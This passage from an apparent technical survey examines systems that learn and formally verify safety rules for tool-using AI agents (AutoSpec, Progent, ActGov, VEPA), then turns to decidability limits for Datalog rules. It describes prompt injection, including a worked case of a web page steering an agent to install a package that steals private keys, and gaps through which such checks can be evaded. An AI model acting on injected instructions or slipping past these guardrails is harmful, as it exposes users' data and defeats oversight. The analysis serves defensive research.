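If two candidates have the same F1, the one with higher precision wins. Any remaining ties go to the candidate with fewer unresolved counterexamples, then to the one with fewer rules. At equal F1, higher precision means lower recall, so this first tie-break favours fewer false alarms over fewer missed dangers.

The evaluation used 291 traces. Of these, 191 came from agents running Python code: 91 unsafe traces from a benchmark of risky code and 100 safe ones that a language model generated. The other 100 came from simulated household robots, and 52 of them were unsafe. The table gives the F1 scores, with false alarms and missed unsafe traces in brackets.

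| Method | Code | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules, unchanged | 0.698 (31, 1) | 0.493 (0, 35) |
| Language model shown ten labelled examples | 0.813 (0, 12) | 0.881 (9, 4) |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0.480 (0, 26) | 0.667 (0, 26) |
| Random edits | 0.692 (32, 1) | 0.493 (0, 35) |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 (2, 0) | 0.933 (4, 3) |

Ma and colleagues say that they measured these scores on traces held out from learning, but the counts don't match that. For the robots, a recall of 0.942 with three misses implies that the test included 52 unsafe traces, which is all of them. For code, AutoSpec's figures imply 48 unsafe traces and those of the other methods imply 38, so the methods can't all have been tested on the same traces. The safe code traces also came from prompts for operations that would not trigger the security predicates, which makes these traces easier to separate from the unsafe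 ones using those predicates.

A separate test on unseen tasks is more informative. The system learned from 70% of the traces in each domain and was tested on the remaining 30%. For code, it achieved an F1 of 0.957, raised no false alarms, and missed about one unsafe trace in twelve. For the robots, its F1 was 0.842 and it missed about one unsafe trace in nine. These are still good results for rules that people can read. Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification, compared with 2.73 for the language model's decisions, which supports the 2021 argument about editing.

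### Fitting examples and proving a property

In CEGIS as Ma and colleagues define it, the verifier checks a candidate on all inputs. AutoSpec's verification stage compares scores on labelled traces. Even a perfect score establishes only this:

P(x) = y for every labelled trace x with label y

An invariant that prohibits something makes a claim about cases whether or not anyone has recorded them:

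P(c) = block for every case c that the invariant prohibits

An edit can improve a rule's score on labelled traces and still break a safety property. Suppose reviewers have labelled 40 traces, 12 of them unsafe, and the only rule blocks every network call. It catches all 12 unsafe traces but also flags eight harmless software installations, so F1 is 24/32 = 0.75. The system proposes an exception for package managers. This removes all eight false alarms and raises F1 to 1, so the system accepts the edit.

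Later, a malicious web page leads the agent to install a package from an attacker's server, and the package's installation script copies the user's private keys. The new rule allows the download, which the old rule would have blocked. The score did not reflect this difference because none of the 40 traces contained such an attack.

The edit could succeed even if one of the 12 unsafe traces were an attack of this kind. The exception would miss that trace, but F1 would still rise from 0.75 to 22/23, or about 0.96. The next round would treat the missed trace as a counterexample and might add a rule for it, but the score does not require the system to catch any particular trace.

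A solver asked for a case that the new rules allow and the old ones block would expose the problem in this edit by returning a network call by a package manager. But even useful exceptions fail this inclusion check, because removing a false alarm means allowing something the old rules blocked. Somebody therefore has to state which new permissions are unacceptable, for example with the invariant "no agent installs software from an unapproved source". If the library has no atom for approved sources, the rules can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary installation, and learning from the existing atoms can't fix that. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for VEPA, whose structural checks do not show that a new rule will generalise.

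### World2Rules

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learns rules that identify dangerous situations on airport runways. It starts from incident reports and records of routine traffic instead of an expert's rules. A language model extracts positive examples from the reports, recording facts such as which aircraft was landing and which was crossing the runway. A vision-language model extracts negative examples from airport images overlaid with routine aircraft movements. Domain experts fix the vocabulary in advance. One learned rule predicts a potential collision if one aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing.

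Because the extracted facts contain errors, the system gives them to the learner in stages. It first pairs each report with one routine observation and runs Popper on the pair, discarding the pair if no rules fit. It then adds the remaining pairs one at a time, relearning the rules after each addition. If Popper can't find rules that classify every accepted example correctly, the system removes examples from the new pair until the rest fit, or drops the pair. Finally, the system deletes any rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many positive examples as the best-supported rule.

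From 300 incident reports, the system produced 15 rules. Wang and colleagues tested them on 38 separate scenarios, 28 of them real, containing 44 runway incursions and 44 negative examples. The rules achieved an F1 of 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for rules written directly by GPT-4o and 50.8% for running ILP once on all the extracted data. They raised no false alarms but missed five of the 44 incursions. With only ten reports, F1 was 52.5%, mainly because the rules caught 36.4% of the incursions, compared with 88.6% after 300 reports. The researchers annotated the test scenarios by hand, so the scores measure only the rules, not any errors a model would make in extracting facts during use.

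Wang and colleagues call ILP the "verification layer" of their system and prove that, before the final deletion, the learned rules imply every accepted positive example and no accepted negative one. After the deletion, only the guarantee about negative examples remains. They call such rules "negative-safe", meaning that the rules never flag an accepted routine example. This prevents false alarms on these examples but does not ensure that the rules detect collisions, since deleting every rule would preserve the guarantee and miss every collision.

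The theorem also excludes the examples that the system discarded, some of which may be accurate reports of unusual accidents. The vocabulary describes a single moment and can't express how a situation develops. If the facts extracted from a near-collision match those of a routine crossing, no rule can flag one without the other, and the system will discard the conflicting evidence. Similarly, if the best-supported rule explains 100 reports, the final deletion removes a rule that correctly explains 15 reports of a rarer kind of accident.

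## Formal checks on proposed rule changes

AutoSpec accepts edits that improve a score on labelled traces, but the score doesn't show what those edits do in cases nobody has recorded. In other systems, a language model proposes a change, and a deterministic program, often an SMT solver, formally checks it and accepts or rejects it before it reaches the live rules.

This design can tolerate an unreliable model, even one under attack, because the check depends only on the rules the model writes. Attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that agents read, a technique called prompt injection. If the model that maintains the rules reads the same text, an attacker can try to persuade it to add a permission, but the solver never reads that text.

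How much safety this provides depends on what the program checks. Progent checks that a new policy narrows the old one, ActGov checks invariants, and VEPA checks that no two rules contradict each other.

### Progent: narrowing or expansion

Progent controls an agent's tool calls. Each of its rules names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, for example that the recipient is on a list or that a file name matches a pattern. Forbidding rules override allowing ones, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches.

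At the start of a task, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Progent's developers assume that the user is honest, so the model sees only trusted text at this point. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the result. It reads the result and writes a new policy only if it decides that an update might be needed. An attacker's text therefore can't cause an update after a call that the model considers uninformative, such as writing a file, but it can influence the updates that follow other calls.

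Let P be the current policy and Q the proposed one. For a given tool with arguments v, write Φ_P(v) for "no forbidding rule in P matches v, and at least one allowing rule does". Q is a narrowing of P if, for every tool,

∀v: Φ_Q(v) → Φ_P(v)

To check the inclusion A(Q) ⊆ A(P) from the first section, the solver Z3 looks for arguments that make Φ_Q true and Φ_P false. If there are none, Progent applies Q immediately. Otherwise it classifies Q as an expansion, which the user must approve, either directly or through rules set up in advance. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one is also an expansion. The variables range over every possible argument value, so the result covers calls that no agent has made.

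The developers illustrate this with a task that involves Slack, a workplace chat service:

1. The model proposes a policy that adds new tools to the first one. This is an expansion, so it waits for approval.
2. After the approval, the model proposes to restrict Slack messages to one recipient, Alice. This is a narrowing, and Progent applies it without asking anyone.
3. The agent tries to send an email. Progent blocks the call and returns a message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments.
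4. The agent carries on and completes the user's task under the same policy.

### Why a chain of narrowings stays safe

Inclusion is transitive. If each update narrows the one before, then

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

and every call that the hundredth policy allows was already allowed by P₀, even if an attacker wrote all hundred updates. Any prohibition that held under P₀ still holds. Since Progent judges each call without regard to earlier ones, the same goes for whole runs: any sequence of calls that gets through the changing policies would also have got through if P₀ had stayed in place.

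That last step fails once permissions have usage limits. The deletion example from *Agenra*, read in reverse, is a counterexample. While the first permission covers either A or B, deleting A uses it up and leaves nothing for B. If someone narrows it to B alone, deleting A uses the second permission instead, and the agent can delete both. If A and B are the only two backups of a database, making one permission stricter has allowed the run someone wanted to prevent. Progent's rules have no usage limits, but anyone who adds limits needs a different check.

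Repeated narrowing may also fail to remove flaws in the initial policy, P₀. If P₀ lets the agent read a private file and post to a public channel, later updates may leave both permissions in place. The developers exclude attacks that work entirely within the permissions a task needs, such as a web page that steers the agent towards one of several legitimate hotels.

An approved expansion has no such guarantee. The solver has shown only that the new policy allows something the old one blocked, and it can return only a single call as a counterexample. Suppose an update lets the agent send money, and the solver's example is a $20 payment to the user's landlord. The reviewer may find this harmless and approve a rule that allows any amount to anyone. A new chain begins after the approval, with a guarantee relative to the policy the reviewer accepted. To know that an invariant survived the expansion,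 one has to check it on the new policy with a separate query, or store it where updates can't change it.

Progent can do the latter by letting an organisation write a fixed *generic policy*, which it checks first. The task's own policy decides only the calls that no generic rule matches, so a call that a generic rule forbids stays blocked whatever anyone approves later. The developers state a stronger guarantee, that the two policies together allow only what the generic policy allows, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. A generic policy with no rule about Slack blocks every Slack call when it runs alone, because blocking is the default. When the policies are combined, the task's policy decides those calls and may allow them.

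### What the experiments with Progent measure

Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with attacks planted in the tools' output. With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

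In these tests an automatic approver accepted every expansion. The developers chose this setting to represent a careless user, which makes the test hard in that sense. But Z3's verdict made no difference to the outcome, since narrowings and expansions both took effect. The figures are evidence that GPT-4o writes sensible policies, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the value of the inclusion check.

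With updates turned off, so that the first policy stayed in force, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Of the automatic settings, accepting narrowings and denying every expansion was the most secure, slightly better than accepting every update. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's burden seems tolerable, at least on tasks as short as these.

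On longer tasks, the problem is that the agent loses permissions it needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Progent on 60 tasks that averaged about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, with about 33 tools available instead of 20. Every task required the agent to change its plan based on what it found, which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 7%. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions among so many tools, and that the errors accumulated until it blocked almost all useful actions.

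The inclusion check does not protect against this because it accepts any narrowing, including a mistaken one. Undoing the mistake then counts as an expansion.

### ActGov: searching for a record that breaks an assertion

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver only before deployment. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of harmless tasks and traces of successful attacks. The Z3 solver checks the complete set of rules against security assertions fixed in advance, an administrator reviews the result, and the rules are then frozen. An ordinary program applies them while the agent is working.

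ActGov first reduces each proposed call and its context to a record with a fixed list of fields and a fixed list of values for each. The rules refer to this record rather than to the raw text of emails or web pages. One field shows whether the action sends data outward, and another shows whether the user's task authorises deletion. For each argument of the call, a field shows where the value came from, with six options that include "the user named it", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". Other fields summarise history, such as whether the agent has already read something sensitive.

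For each assertion, Z3 looks for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

Here Domain(r) means that r is a legal record, and Policy(r, v) means that the rules give r the decision v. A counterexample to the assertion "no outbound action gets its recipient from injected content" would be a record with an outbound action, a recipient from injected content and the decision "allow". ActGov passes any counterexample back for another round of drafting and deploys the rules only when Z3 reports that no assertion has one.

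Because this is an invariant check, a new version can pass even if it allows many actions that the old one blocked. A version that denied every action would also pass, unless one of the assertions required some action to be allowed.

### What a finite record leaves out

Because the number of records is finite, Z3 can in principle always answer the query, and the rules can apply to recipients and files that didn't exist when the model drafted them. However, ActGov must treat two actions alike if they produce the same record. No field in its published catalogue holds an amount of money, so payments of $50 and $50,000 to the same payee get the same decision if their arguments came from the same kinds of source.

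One can add a field for any distinction that turns out to matter, and many fields in the catalogue seem to have been added this way. One is for reading the bank balance after a payment, and another is for overwriting a GitHub repository by force when the task didn't require it. Each covers a situation that a person or a model had already identified.

Domain(r) is also an assumption, like those discussed earlier for simplifying propositional rules. If it excludes a combination of values that can occur in practice, the proof doesn't cover that combination. Z3 also checks only the record, not the email it represents. A language model fills in several of the fields, including the one for an argument's origin. If it labels an attacker's address as one that the user named, the rules, applied as written, will allow a message that should be blocked.

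### ActGov's results

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, with Progent for comparison.

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
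| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |

ActGov preserves far more of the agent's usefulness than Progent on AgentDyn, but somewhat less on AgentDojo. The comparison somewhat favors ActGov, because GPT-5.5 refined its rules over ten rounds, with human review, using half of each benchmark's attack cases. Progent writes its policy from the user's request, without any such refinement.

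The "unseen test split" for AgentDyn also included some of the tasks from which the rules had been drafted, although the attacks were new combinations. With another model, MiniMax-M2.5, ActGov completed 61.7% of tasks when there was no attack. That is 37 out of 60 and can't be a whole number out of 30, so the test must have included all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested each set of rules on the other benchmark and found that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Rules developed on AgentDojo let it complete only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 60.0% for rules developed on AgentDyn. Rules developed on AgentDyn let it complete 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 75.5% for rules developed on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded in either case, but attacks are easy to prevent when the agent can do so little. The two published rule sets contain 16 and 11 rules,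 and only eight appear in both.

Task completion also depends on which model drafts the rules. In a five-round version with no human review, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks under rules from DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only 31.7% and 28.3% under rules from two other models. Attack success was below 1% for all three. Passing the security check evidently does little to distinguish a usable rule set from one that blocks most of the work.

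### VEPA: rules that change during use

Nguyen and colleagues' system, VEPA, revises its rules while the agent is deployed. After each batch of events, VEPA receives labels for some of them, and a language model uses the mistakes to propose a patch. The patch can add, delete, rewrite or merge rules, or split one into narrower ones. VEPA tries up to 30 patches per update.

A language model first converts each event into a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field takes its value from a fixed list. A rule consists of conditions joined by "and", followed by "allow" or "refuse". Each condition requires a field's value to be either in a given set or outside it.

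The verifier rejects any patch that produces an invalid rule or a conflict. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible event matches both. This is easy to check because each condition restricts a single field. For every field, one takes the values that both rules accept, and the rules overlap exactly when no field is left without a value. Consider these two:

- Refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external.
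- Allow if the sender has authorisation.

The two rules overlap because the first applies whether or not the sender is authorised, and authorisation is the second rule's only condition. An authorised sender who emails confidential data to an outsider matches both rules, so the verifier returns this event as a counterexample. The model could repair the patch by limiting the second rule to internal recipients.

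VEPA starts with no rules, and every accepted patch leaves the rule set free of conflicts, so the rule set is always conflict-free. This holds for every event the fields can express, including events nobody has seen. VEPA therefore doesn't need one kind of decision to override the other.

However, this guarantee does not cover what the rules decide. A patch could replace a rule against sending confidential data outside with one that allows it. The new rule set would still be valid and free of conflicts, but it would make the opposite decision in every case the old rule covered. VEPA relies on past examples to stop such a patch.

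### How VEPA handles regression

VEPA defines a regression as a labelled event that the old rules decided correctly and the new rules decide incorrectly. It keeps all the events that the old rules decided correctly, and scores each candidate on how well it preserves those decisions and, separately, on how well it repairs the known mistakes. Both scores use an F1 averaged over "allow" and "refuse" decisions. Among the candidates with the best trade-offs between the two, VEPA picks the one whose lower score is highest.

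The system therefore trades avoiding regressions against making repairs, and it can choose a patch that breaks decisions that used to be right. If one candidate scores 0.70 for repairs and 1.00 for preservation, and another scores 0.90 and 0.92, the system picks the second because its lower score is 0.90, compared with 0.70 for the first. In an experiment that combined three benchmarks, later updates made VEPA wrong on 3.8% of the examples that all the compared methods had first decided correctly. The figure for the next-best method, an incrementally trained decision tree, was 6.6%.

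One could turn this score into a hard constraint by rejecting every patch that changes a correct decision. Mislabelled events would then lock in errors, and the constraint would still cover only recorded events. Two rule sets that agree on the whole archive get the same score, however much they differ on other events.

*DoppelVet* (2026) gives an example of this problem in agents that update themselves. The researchers ran every candidate update in six small simulated environments and grouped updates with the same task reward and number of steps, the only information available to the verifier. In four of the six environments, updates in the same group differed in safety. In one environment, four updates each earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two scored 50 for safety and the other two scored 0.

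### Merged rules are never proved equivalent

VEPA instructs its language model to merge rules only if doing so preserves the intended behaviour. The verifier then checks the result for validity and conflicts, and the system scores it on past events like any other patch. VEPA never proves that a merged rule is equivalent to the rules it replaces.

Most pairs of rules can't be merged exactly. Since a rule is a single list of conditions joined by "and", an exact merger exists only if the two rules differ in one field or if one already covers the other. Suppose one rule allows the agent to send project updates to managers, and another allows it to send payroll files to accountants. The obvious merger allows the agent to send either one to either group, so managers can receive payroll files. Unless a refusing rule covers that case, the verifier will accept this merger. The score won't change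 either if no past event involved sending payroll files to a manager.

An equivalence check would be easy to add. All the fields have finite lists of values, so SAT solvers can answer the query as they do for propositional rules. An inclusion check would be enough to show whether a merger allows anything new.

### Evidence before activation

A verified rule doesn't affect decisions until enough labelled events support it. VEPA starts from a uniform prior on the rule's error rate and updates it with each labelled event that the rule matches. After s events that agree with the rule and c that contradict it, the distribution of the error rate is Beta(1 + c, 1 + s). The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5%.

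After s supporting events and no contradictions, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1)). This is 5.2% after 12 supporting events and 4.8% after 13, so the rule needs 13 to bring the median below 5%. It needs about 32 if one event contradicts it and about 51 if two do. If later evidence pushes the median back above 5%, the rule loses its authority.

The median is a weak criterion because, after 13 supporting events, the probability under the model that the true error rate is above 5% is still 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Lowering that probability to 5% would take 58 supporting events. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could become active with little feedback. They warn that the counts are optimistic because the evidence for a new rule includes the events that led the language model to write it.

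The threshold also means that a logically equivalent edit can change what the system does. Suppose an active rule has 20 supporting events and a patch splits it into two rules that together cover the same cases. Each new rule is supported only by the events it matches, so if each matches ten, neither is active. Events that match them go to the fallback, which may be another language model, until more evidence arrives. Conversely, merging two rules that each had too little support can produce an active rule. A proof of equivalence would therefore have to compare the active rules, not just the verified ones.

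### VEPA's results

Nguyen and colleagues first measured how well the active rules decided the events they covered. By the final round, the rules covered 80% to 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark. Their F1 was 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, a set of harmful and harmless agent actions, and 0.76 on ATBench, which concerns tool-use failures. The best alternatives scored 0.79 and 0.67 on the same events.

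These scores are hard to reconcile with error rates of around 5%. If the covered events were split about evenly between "allow" and "refuse", as the benchmarks are, an F1 of 0.76 would mean roughly one wrong decision in four. The score is cumulative, so early mistakes explain some of the gap, but testing rules on the same evidence used to propose them is another likely cause.

Removing the verifier lowered F1 on the combined benchmarks by 0.13, more than removing any other part. Removing the evidence threshold lowered it by only 0.03. So the conflict check seems worth having for its accuracy gain, apart from any guarantee it provides.

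When each feedback label had a 10% chance of being flipped, VEPA reached an F1 of about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the best guardrail that stores its lessons as text. In a second test, only feedback on prompt-injection examples was corrupted, and VEPA reached 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the strongest alternative.

The first of these tests counts only events that active rules cover. If one label in ten is flipped, about 10% of the evidence on even a perfect rule will contradict it. Over time, the rule's estimated error rate should settle near 10%, above the threshold, and the rule should lose its authority. Noise could therefore send more and more events to the fallback without lowering the reported score.

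VEPA can't learn a distinction that its fields don't express, and it doesn't revise the fields. Its rules also can't describe sequences of actions, so they can't express "never send a file after reading the password store" unless a field already summarises that history.

### A pipeline with the checks still to come

In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. A language model breaks down a goal, such as merging into heavy traffic, into conditions and translates them into logical rules. A verification engine is meant to check the rules' syntax, their consistency with existing rules and their effect on safety invariants. The published experiment covers only the language model's steps. GPT-4o mini wrote the rules for two driving scenarios and judged which conditions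 were necessary. Rehan and colleagues leave automated solvers for conflicts with existing rules to future work.

Two of the translated rules show why a consistency check alone would not be enough. Under the first, a car has safe distances in front and behind whenever traffic is not dense. Under the second, a car with safe distances that isn't changing lanes does not collide. Together they imply that a car that stays in its lane in light traffic never has a collision. A consistency check would accept both rules because they don't contradict each other, but the first is false, since a car can be tailgated even in light traffic.

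The table compares the three systems that have a working checker.

| System | Claim proved | Domain of the proof | What is only tested | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The new policy allows no call that the old one blocked | All tool calls, with any argument values | Whether the first policy and any expansions are suitable, and whether the agent can still do its work | Nobody for a narrowing; the user or the user's preset rules for an expansion |
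| ActGov | The rules violate none of the fixed security assertions | All legal records in a finite schema | Whether records describe the real action correctly, and whether the rules suit new tasks | An administrator, before deployment |
| VEPA | Every rule is valid, and no two rules give opposite decisions on one event | All events that the fixed fields can express | Regressions, the effects of merging, each rule's error rate and the conversion of events into records | Nobody; a verified rule becomes active when it has enough evidence |

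## Rules with variables: what can no longer be decided

Progent, ActGov and VEPA check one tool call or one record at a time, which keeps their formal verification manageable. But many permissions depend on relations among people, teams and files. Suppose an agent may read a file if one of the agent's teams contains the file's owner, directly or through other teams. Datalog can express this in three rules, where has(t, x) means that x, which may itself be a team, is a direct member of team t.

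1. contains(t, x) if has(t, x).
2. contains(t, x) if has(t, s) and contains(s, x).
3. may_read(a, f) if has(t, a), contains(t, o) and owns(o, f).

Rule 2 is recursive because "contains" appears in both its condition and its conclusion. Applying it repeatedly follows a chain of nested teams of any length.

For a company with five teams, a fixed list of atoms can do the same job by spelling out every possible chain. But if someone adds a sixth team between two others, the list may omit the only chain to a file's owner.

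Even with variables, a specification without recursion needs one rule for direct members, another for members of a nested team, another for two levels of nesting, and so on without end. Hansen (2025) points out in *Relating Answer Set Programming and Many-sorted Logics for Formal Verification* that even first-order logic, which adds "for every object" and "for some object" to "and", "or" and "not", cannot express such a relation.

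No first-order formula φ(t, x) can mean "some chain of links leads from team t to person x". This follows from compactness, the property that a whole list of first-order conditions can hold together if every finite part of it can. Suppose such a formula existed, and consider a list containing it and, for every length n, the condition "no chain of n links leads from t to x". Any finite part of this list can hold, because the chain can be longer than the lengths that part excludes. The whole list can therefore hold, so φ would be true of a team and a person with no chain between them.

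### Where undecidability comes from

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that validity in first-order logic is undecidable. A formula is valid if it is true whatever objects exist and however they relate. Every valid formula has a proof, so a program that tries all proofs in turn will eventually find one, but it may search forever if the formula is invalid.

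A company has only finitely many teams and files, but considering only finite collections changes which formulas are valid. For example, no finite network can meet these three conditions: every server has exactly one backup server, no two servers share a backup, and some server is nobody's backup. In a network of n servers, the n different backups would include every server, so none would be left over. An infinite row of servers can meet the conditions if each server's backup is the next one along. A rule's exception for such networks can therefore never apply in practice, but no first-order proof can show this, because the proof would also have to hold for the infinite row.

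Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that validity remains undecidable even when only finite systems are considered. A program that tries larger and larger finite systems will find a counterexample if one exists, but no program can list exactly the formulas that hold in every finite system. When infinite systems are also allowed, a program can list the valid formulas but not the ones that have counterexamples.

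A short reduction, adapted from the University of Washington's *Theory of Query Languages*, carries this result over to rules. Take any first-order sentence φ and compare two rules:

- Allow x if x is on the list R.
- Allow x if x is on the list R, unless φ is true.

If φ doesn't mention R, the rules are equivalent exactly when φ is false in every finite system. A program that could always decide whether such rules are equivalent could also decide whether a given sentence is true in some finite system, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows is impossible.

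This argument needs conditions with "not" and "for every", which plain Datalog lacks. But Datalog has recursion, and Shmueli (1993) proved in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* that recursion is enough to prevent any program from deciding equivalence, or even inclusion, for all pairs of Datalog rule sets.

The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of replacement rules that generate strings of symbols. Suppose a help desk records up(x, y) when x escalates a ticket to y, and back(x, y) when x hands one back to y. Two rules define a relation S:

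- S(x, y) if up(x, z) and back(z, y).
- S(x, y) if up(x, z), S(z, w) and back(w, y).

S(x, y) holds when some path from x to y consists of a number of "up" links followed by the same number of "back" links. The rules mirror a grammar with the replacements S → up back and S → up S back, which generates the same sequences as strings. One can translate other context-free grammars in the same way. (Shmueli stores the symbols as data, which takes some extra bookkeeping.)

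Two grammars, G₁ and G₂, can be translated into two rule sets. If G₂ generates every string that G₁ does, then the second rule set connects every pair of people that the first connects. If G₁ generates a string that G₂ doesn't, then in a database consisting of a single chain of people whose links spell that string, the first rule set connects the two ends of the chain and the second does not. Inclusion therefore holds between the rule sets exactly when it holds between the grammars.

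No program can decide inclusion between grammars, because such a program could also decide whether other programs halt. For any program M, one can write a grammar that generates every string except a complete record of M running until it halts. This grammar generates all strings exactly when M never halts, and Turing proved that no program can decide that in general.

According to a corollary that Shmueli credits to Gaifman, no program can decide, for every Datalog rule set, whether a rule can be simplified by deleting one condition without changing the results. For example, if a rule requires both a G₁ path and a G₂ path between two people, the second condition is redundant exactly when G₂ generates every string that G₁ does. In the propositional case, a single solver query found redundant conditions.

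Shmueli shows that it is still decidable whether a rule set can ever allow anything. The test runs the rules on a database with a single object about which every possible fact is true. Any derivation from a real database still works when all its objects are merged into one, because Datalog has no "not" and so extra facts cannot invalidate a derivation. An administrator can therefore still find a permission that never applies.

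### Settling individual pairs

Undecidability excludes a method that works for every pair of rule sets. It doesn't mean that any particular pair is beyond proof. Suppose someone replaces Rule 2 of the team policy with a version that extends the chain at the other end:

- Original: contains(t, x) if has(t, s) and contains(s, x).
- Rewrite: contains(t, x) if contains(t, s) and has(s, x).

Both versions derive contains(t, x) exactly when a chain of "has" links leads from t to x. A short induction on the length of the chain proves this for companies of every size. Rule 1 handles a single link. For a longer chain, the original removes the first link and the rewrite removes the last, leaving a shorter chain in both cases.

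A mechanical test can also settle many pairs. *Datalog Expressivity and Containment* (Krötzsch, 2025) explains how to check whether a rule set already implies a given rule. If a learner proposes "contains(t, x) if has(t, s) and has(s, x)", the test introduces three new objects, t₀, s₀ and x₀, and records only the facts that the proposed rule requires, has(t₀, s₀) and has(s₀, x₀). It then runs the existing rules on these facts. Rule 1 derives contains(s₀, x₀), and Rule 2 then derives contains(t₀, x₀). This is the conclusion of the proposed rule, so the rule is redundant in every database. If the conclusion had not appeared, the invented facts would have been a counterexample.

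Two rule sets are equivalent if each implies every rule of the other. But equivalent rule sets can fail this test, as the team rewrite shows. The original rules can't derive contains(t₀, x₀) from contains(t₀, s₀) and has(s₀, x₀), because no "has" link starts at t₀. The test also fails in the other direction, even though the induction proved the two versions equivalent.

The difference matters if "contains" can also be an input. Suppose a partner company says that its Blue team is somewhere inside its Red team, without naming the teams in between, and someone records this as contains(Red, Blue). If Olga is on the Blue team, the rewrite derives that Red contains her and the original doesn't. The induction depends on all facts about "contains" coming from the rules. Krötzsch gives an even simpler failure, where two rule sets differ only in the name of their recursive predicate. They give the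 same answers to queries, but neither implies any rule of the other.

### Decidable cases and their price

One way to keep the problem decidable is to give up recursion. Database researchers call a single nonrecursive rule, with its conditions joined by "and", a conjunctive query. For such queries, Krötzsch's test is exact and the problem is in NP, but they can follow chains only up to a fixed length. A larger rule set without recursion can be expanded into a list of conjunctive queries, though the list may be exponentially longer.

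Intermediate options exist. According to *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (2014), one can decide whether a recursive rule set stays within the limits of a non-recursive one, although the problem is complete for triple-exponential time. If every derived predicate has only one argument, as in "x is somewhere inside the security team", comparing two recursive rule sets takes double-exponential time. (Cedar restricts its rules so that a solver can always compare them.)

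Another option keeps recursion but requires uniform containment, so the results must agree whatever facts someone adds, including facts about derived predicates. Sagiv proved in *Optimizing Datalog Programs* that uniform equivalence is decidable for Datalog, and gave an algorithm for minimising rule sets under it. However, this stricter requirement rejects some correct rewrites, such as the one for teams.

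Eiter, Fink and colleagues proved in *Strong and Uniform Equivalence in Answer-Set Programming* that uniform equivalence becomes undecidable once the rules contain even one condition with default negation ("not"). Strong equivalence, which covers additions of any rules, remains decidable, provided the rules contain no functions or arithmetic. The two notions coincide for rules without "not".

Strong equivalence is decidable because any counterexample can be shrunk to a limited size. Suppose a pair of sets (X, Y), as in the here-and-there test, satisfies rule set P but not Q, and mentions infinitely many objects. It fails for Q because of one rule applied to finitely many objects. If only these objects and those named in the rules are kept, that rule still fails, and P's rules still hold because a statement about all objects can't become false when there are fewer of them. It is therefore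 enough to search databases with one object per variable in addition to the objects named in the rules. The worst case is still exponentially harder than for propositional rules, unless the number of variables per rule has a fixed limit.

The same idea works for a fragment of first-order logic that Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel studied in 1928. Its formulas begin with "for some" quantifiers, followed by "for every" quantifiers, and contain no functions. If such a formula can be true, it can be true with only as many objects as it has "for some" variables and named constants combined, or with one object if it has neither.

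A SAT solver can check whether the non-recursive rule "an agent may read a file if it shares a team with the owner" is equivalent to a rewrite that adds "and the team is not suspended". A counterexample needs an agent, a file, an owner and a team that satisfy the old rule, while no choice of owner and team satisfies the new one for that agent and file. Four objects are enough, so the solver needs only 36 atoms: 16 possible "has" facts, 16 "owns" facts and four "suspended" facts. It would return a counterexample in which the shared team is suspended.

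This fragment can't express recursion or a condition such as "every team has a leader", which puts "for some" after "for every". If a rule requires a team whose members have *all* completed training, the formula for a disagreement also falls outside the fragment, because it contains "for every team there is an untrained member".

If the rules fit no decidable fragment, one can still check all cases with up to n objects. Suppose someone replaces the recursive team policy with rules that follow at most three links. The smallest case where the two policies disagree has four nested teams, an agent in the outermost, an owner in the innermost, and a file. That is seven objects, so a check of up to six misses it. Many real mistakes show up in small cases, but without a theorem that limits the size of counterexamples, finding none in small cases does not prove that larger companies have none.

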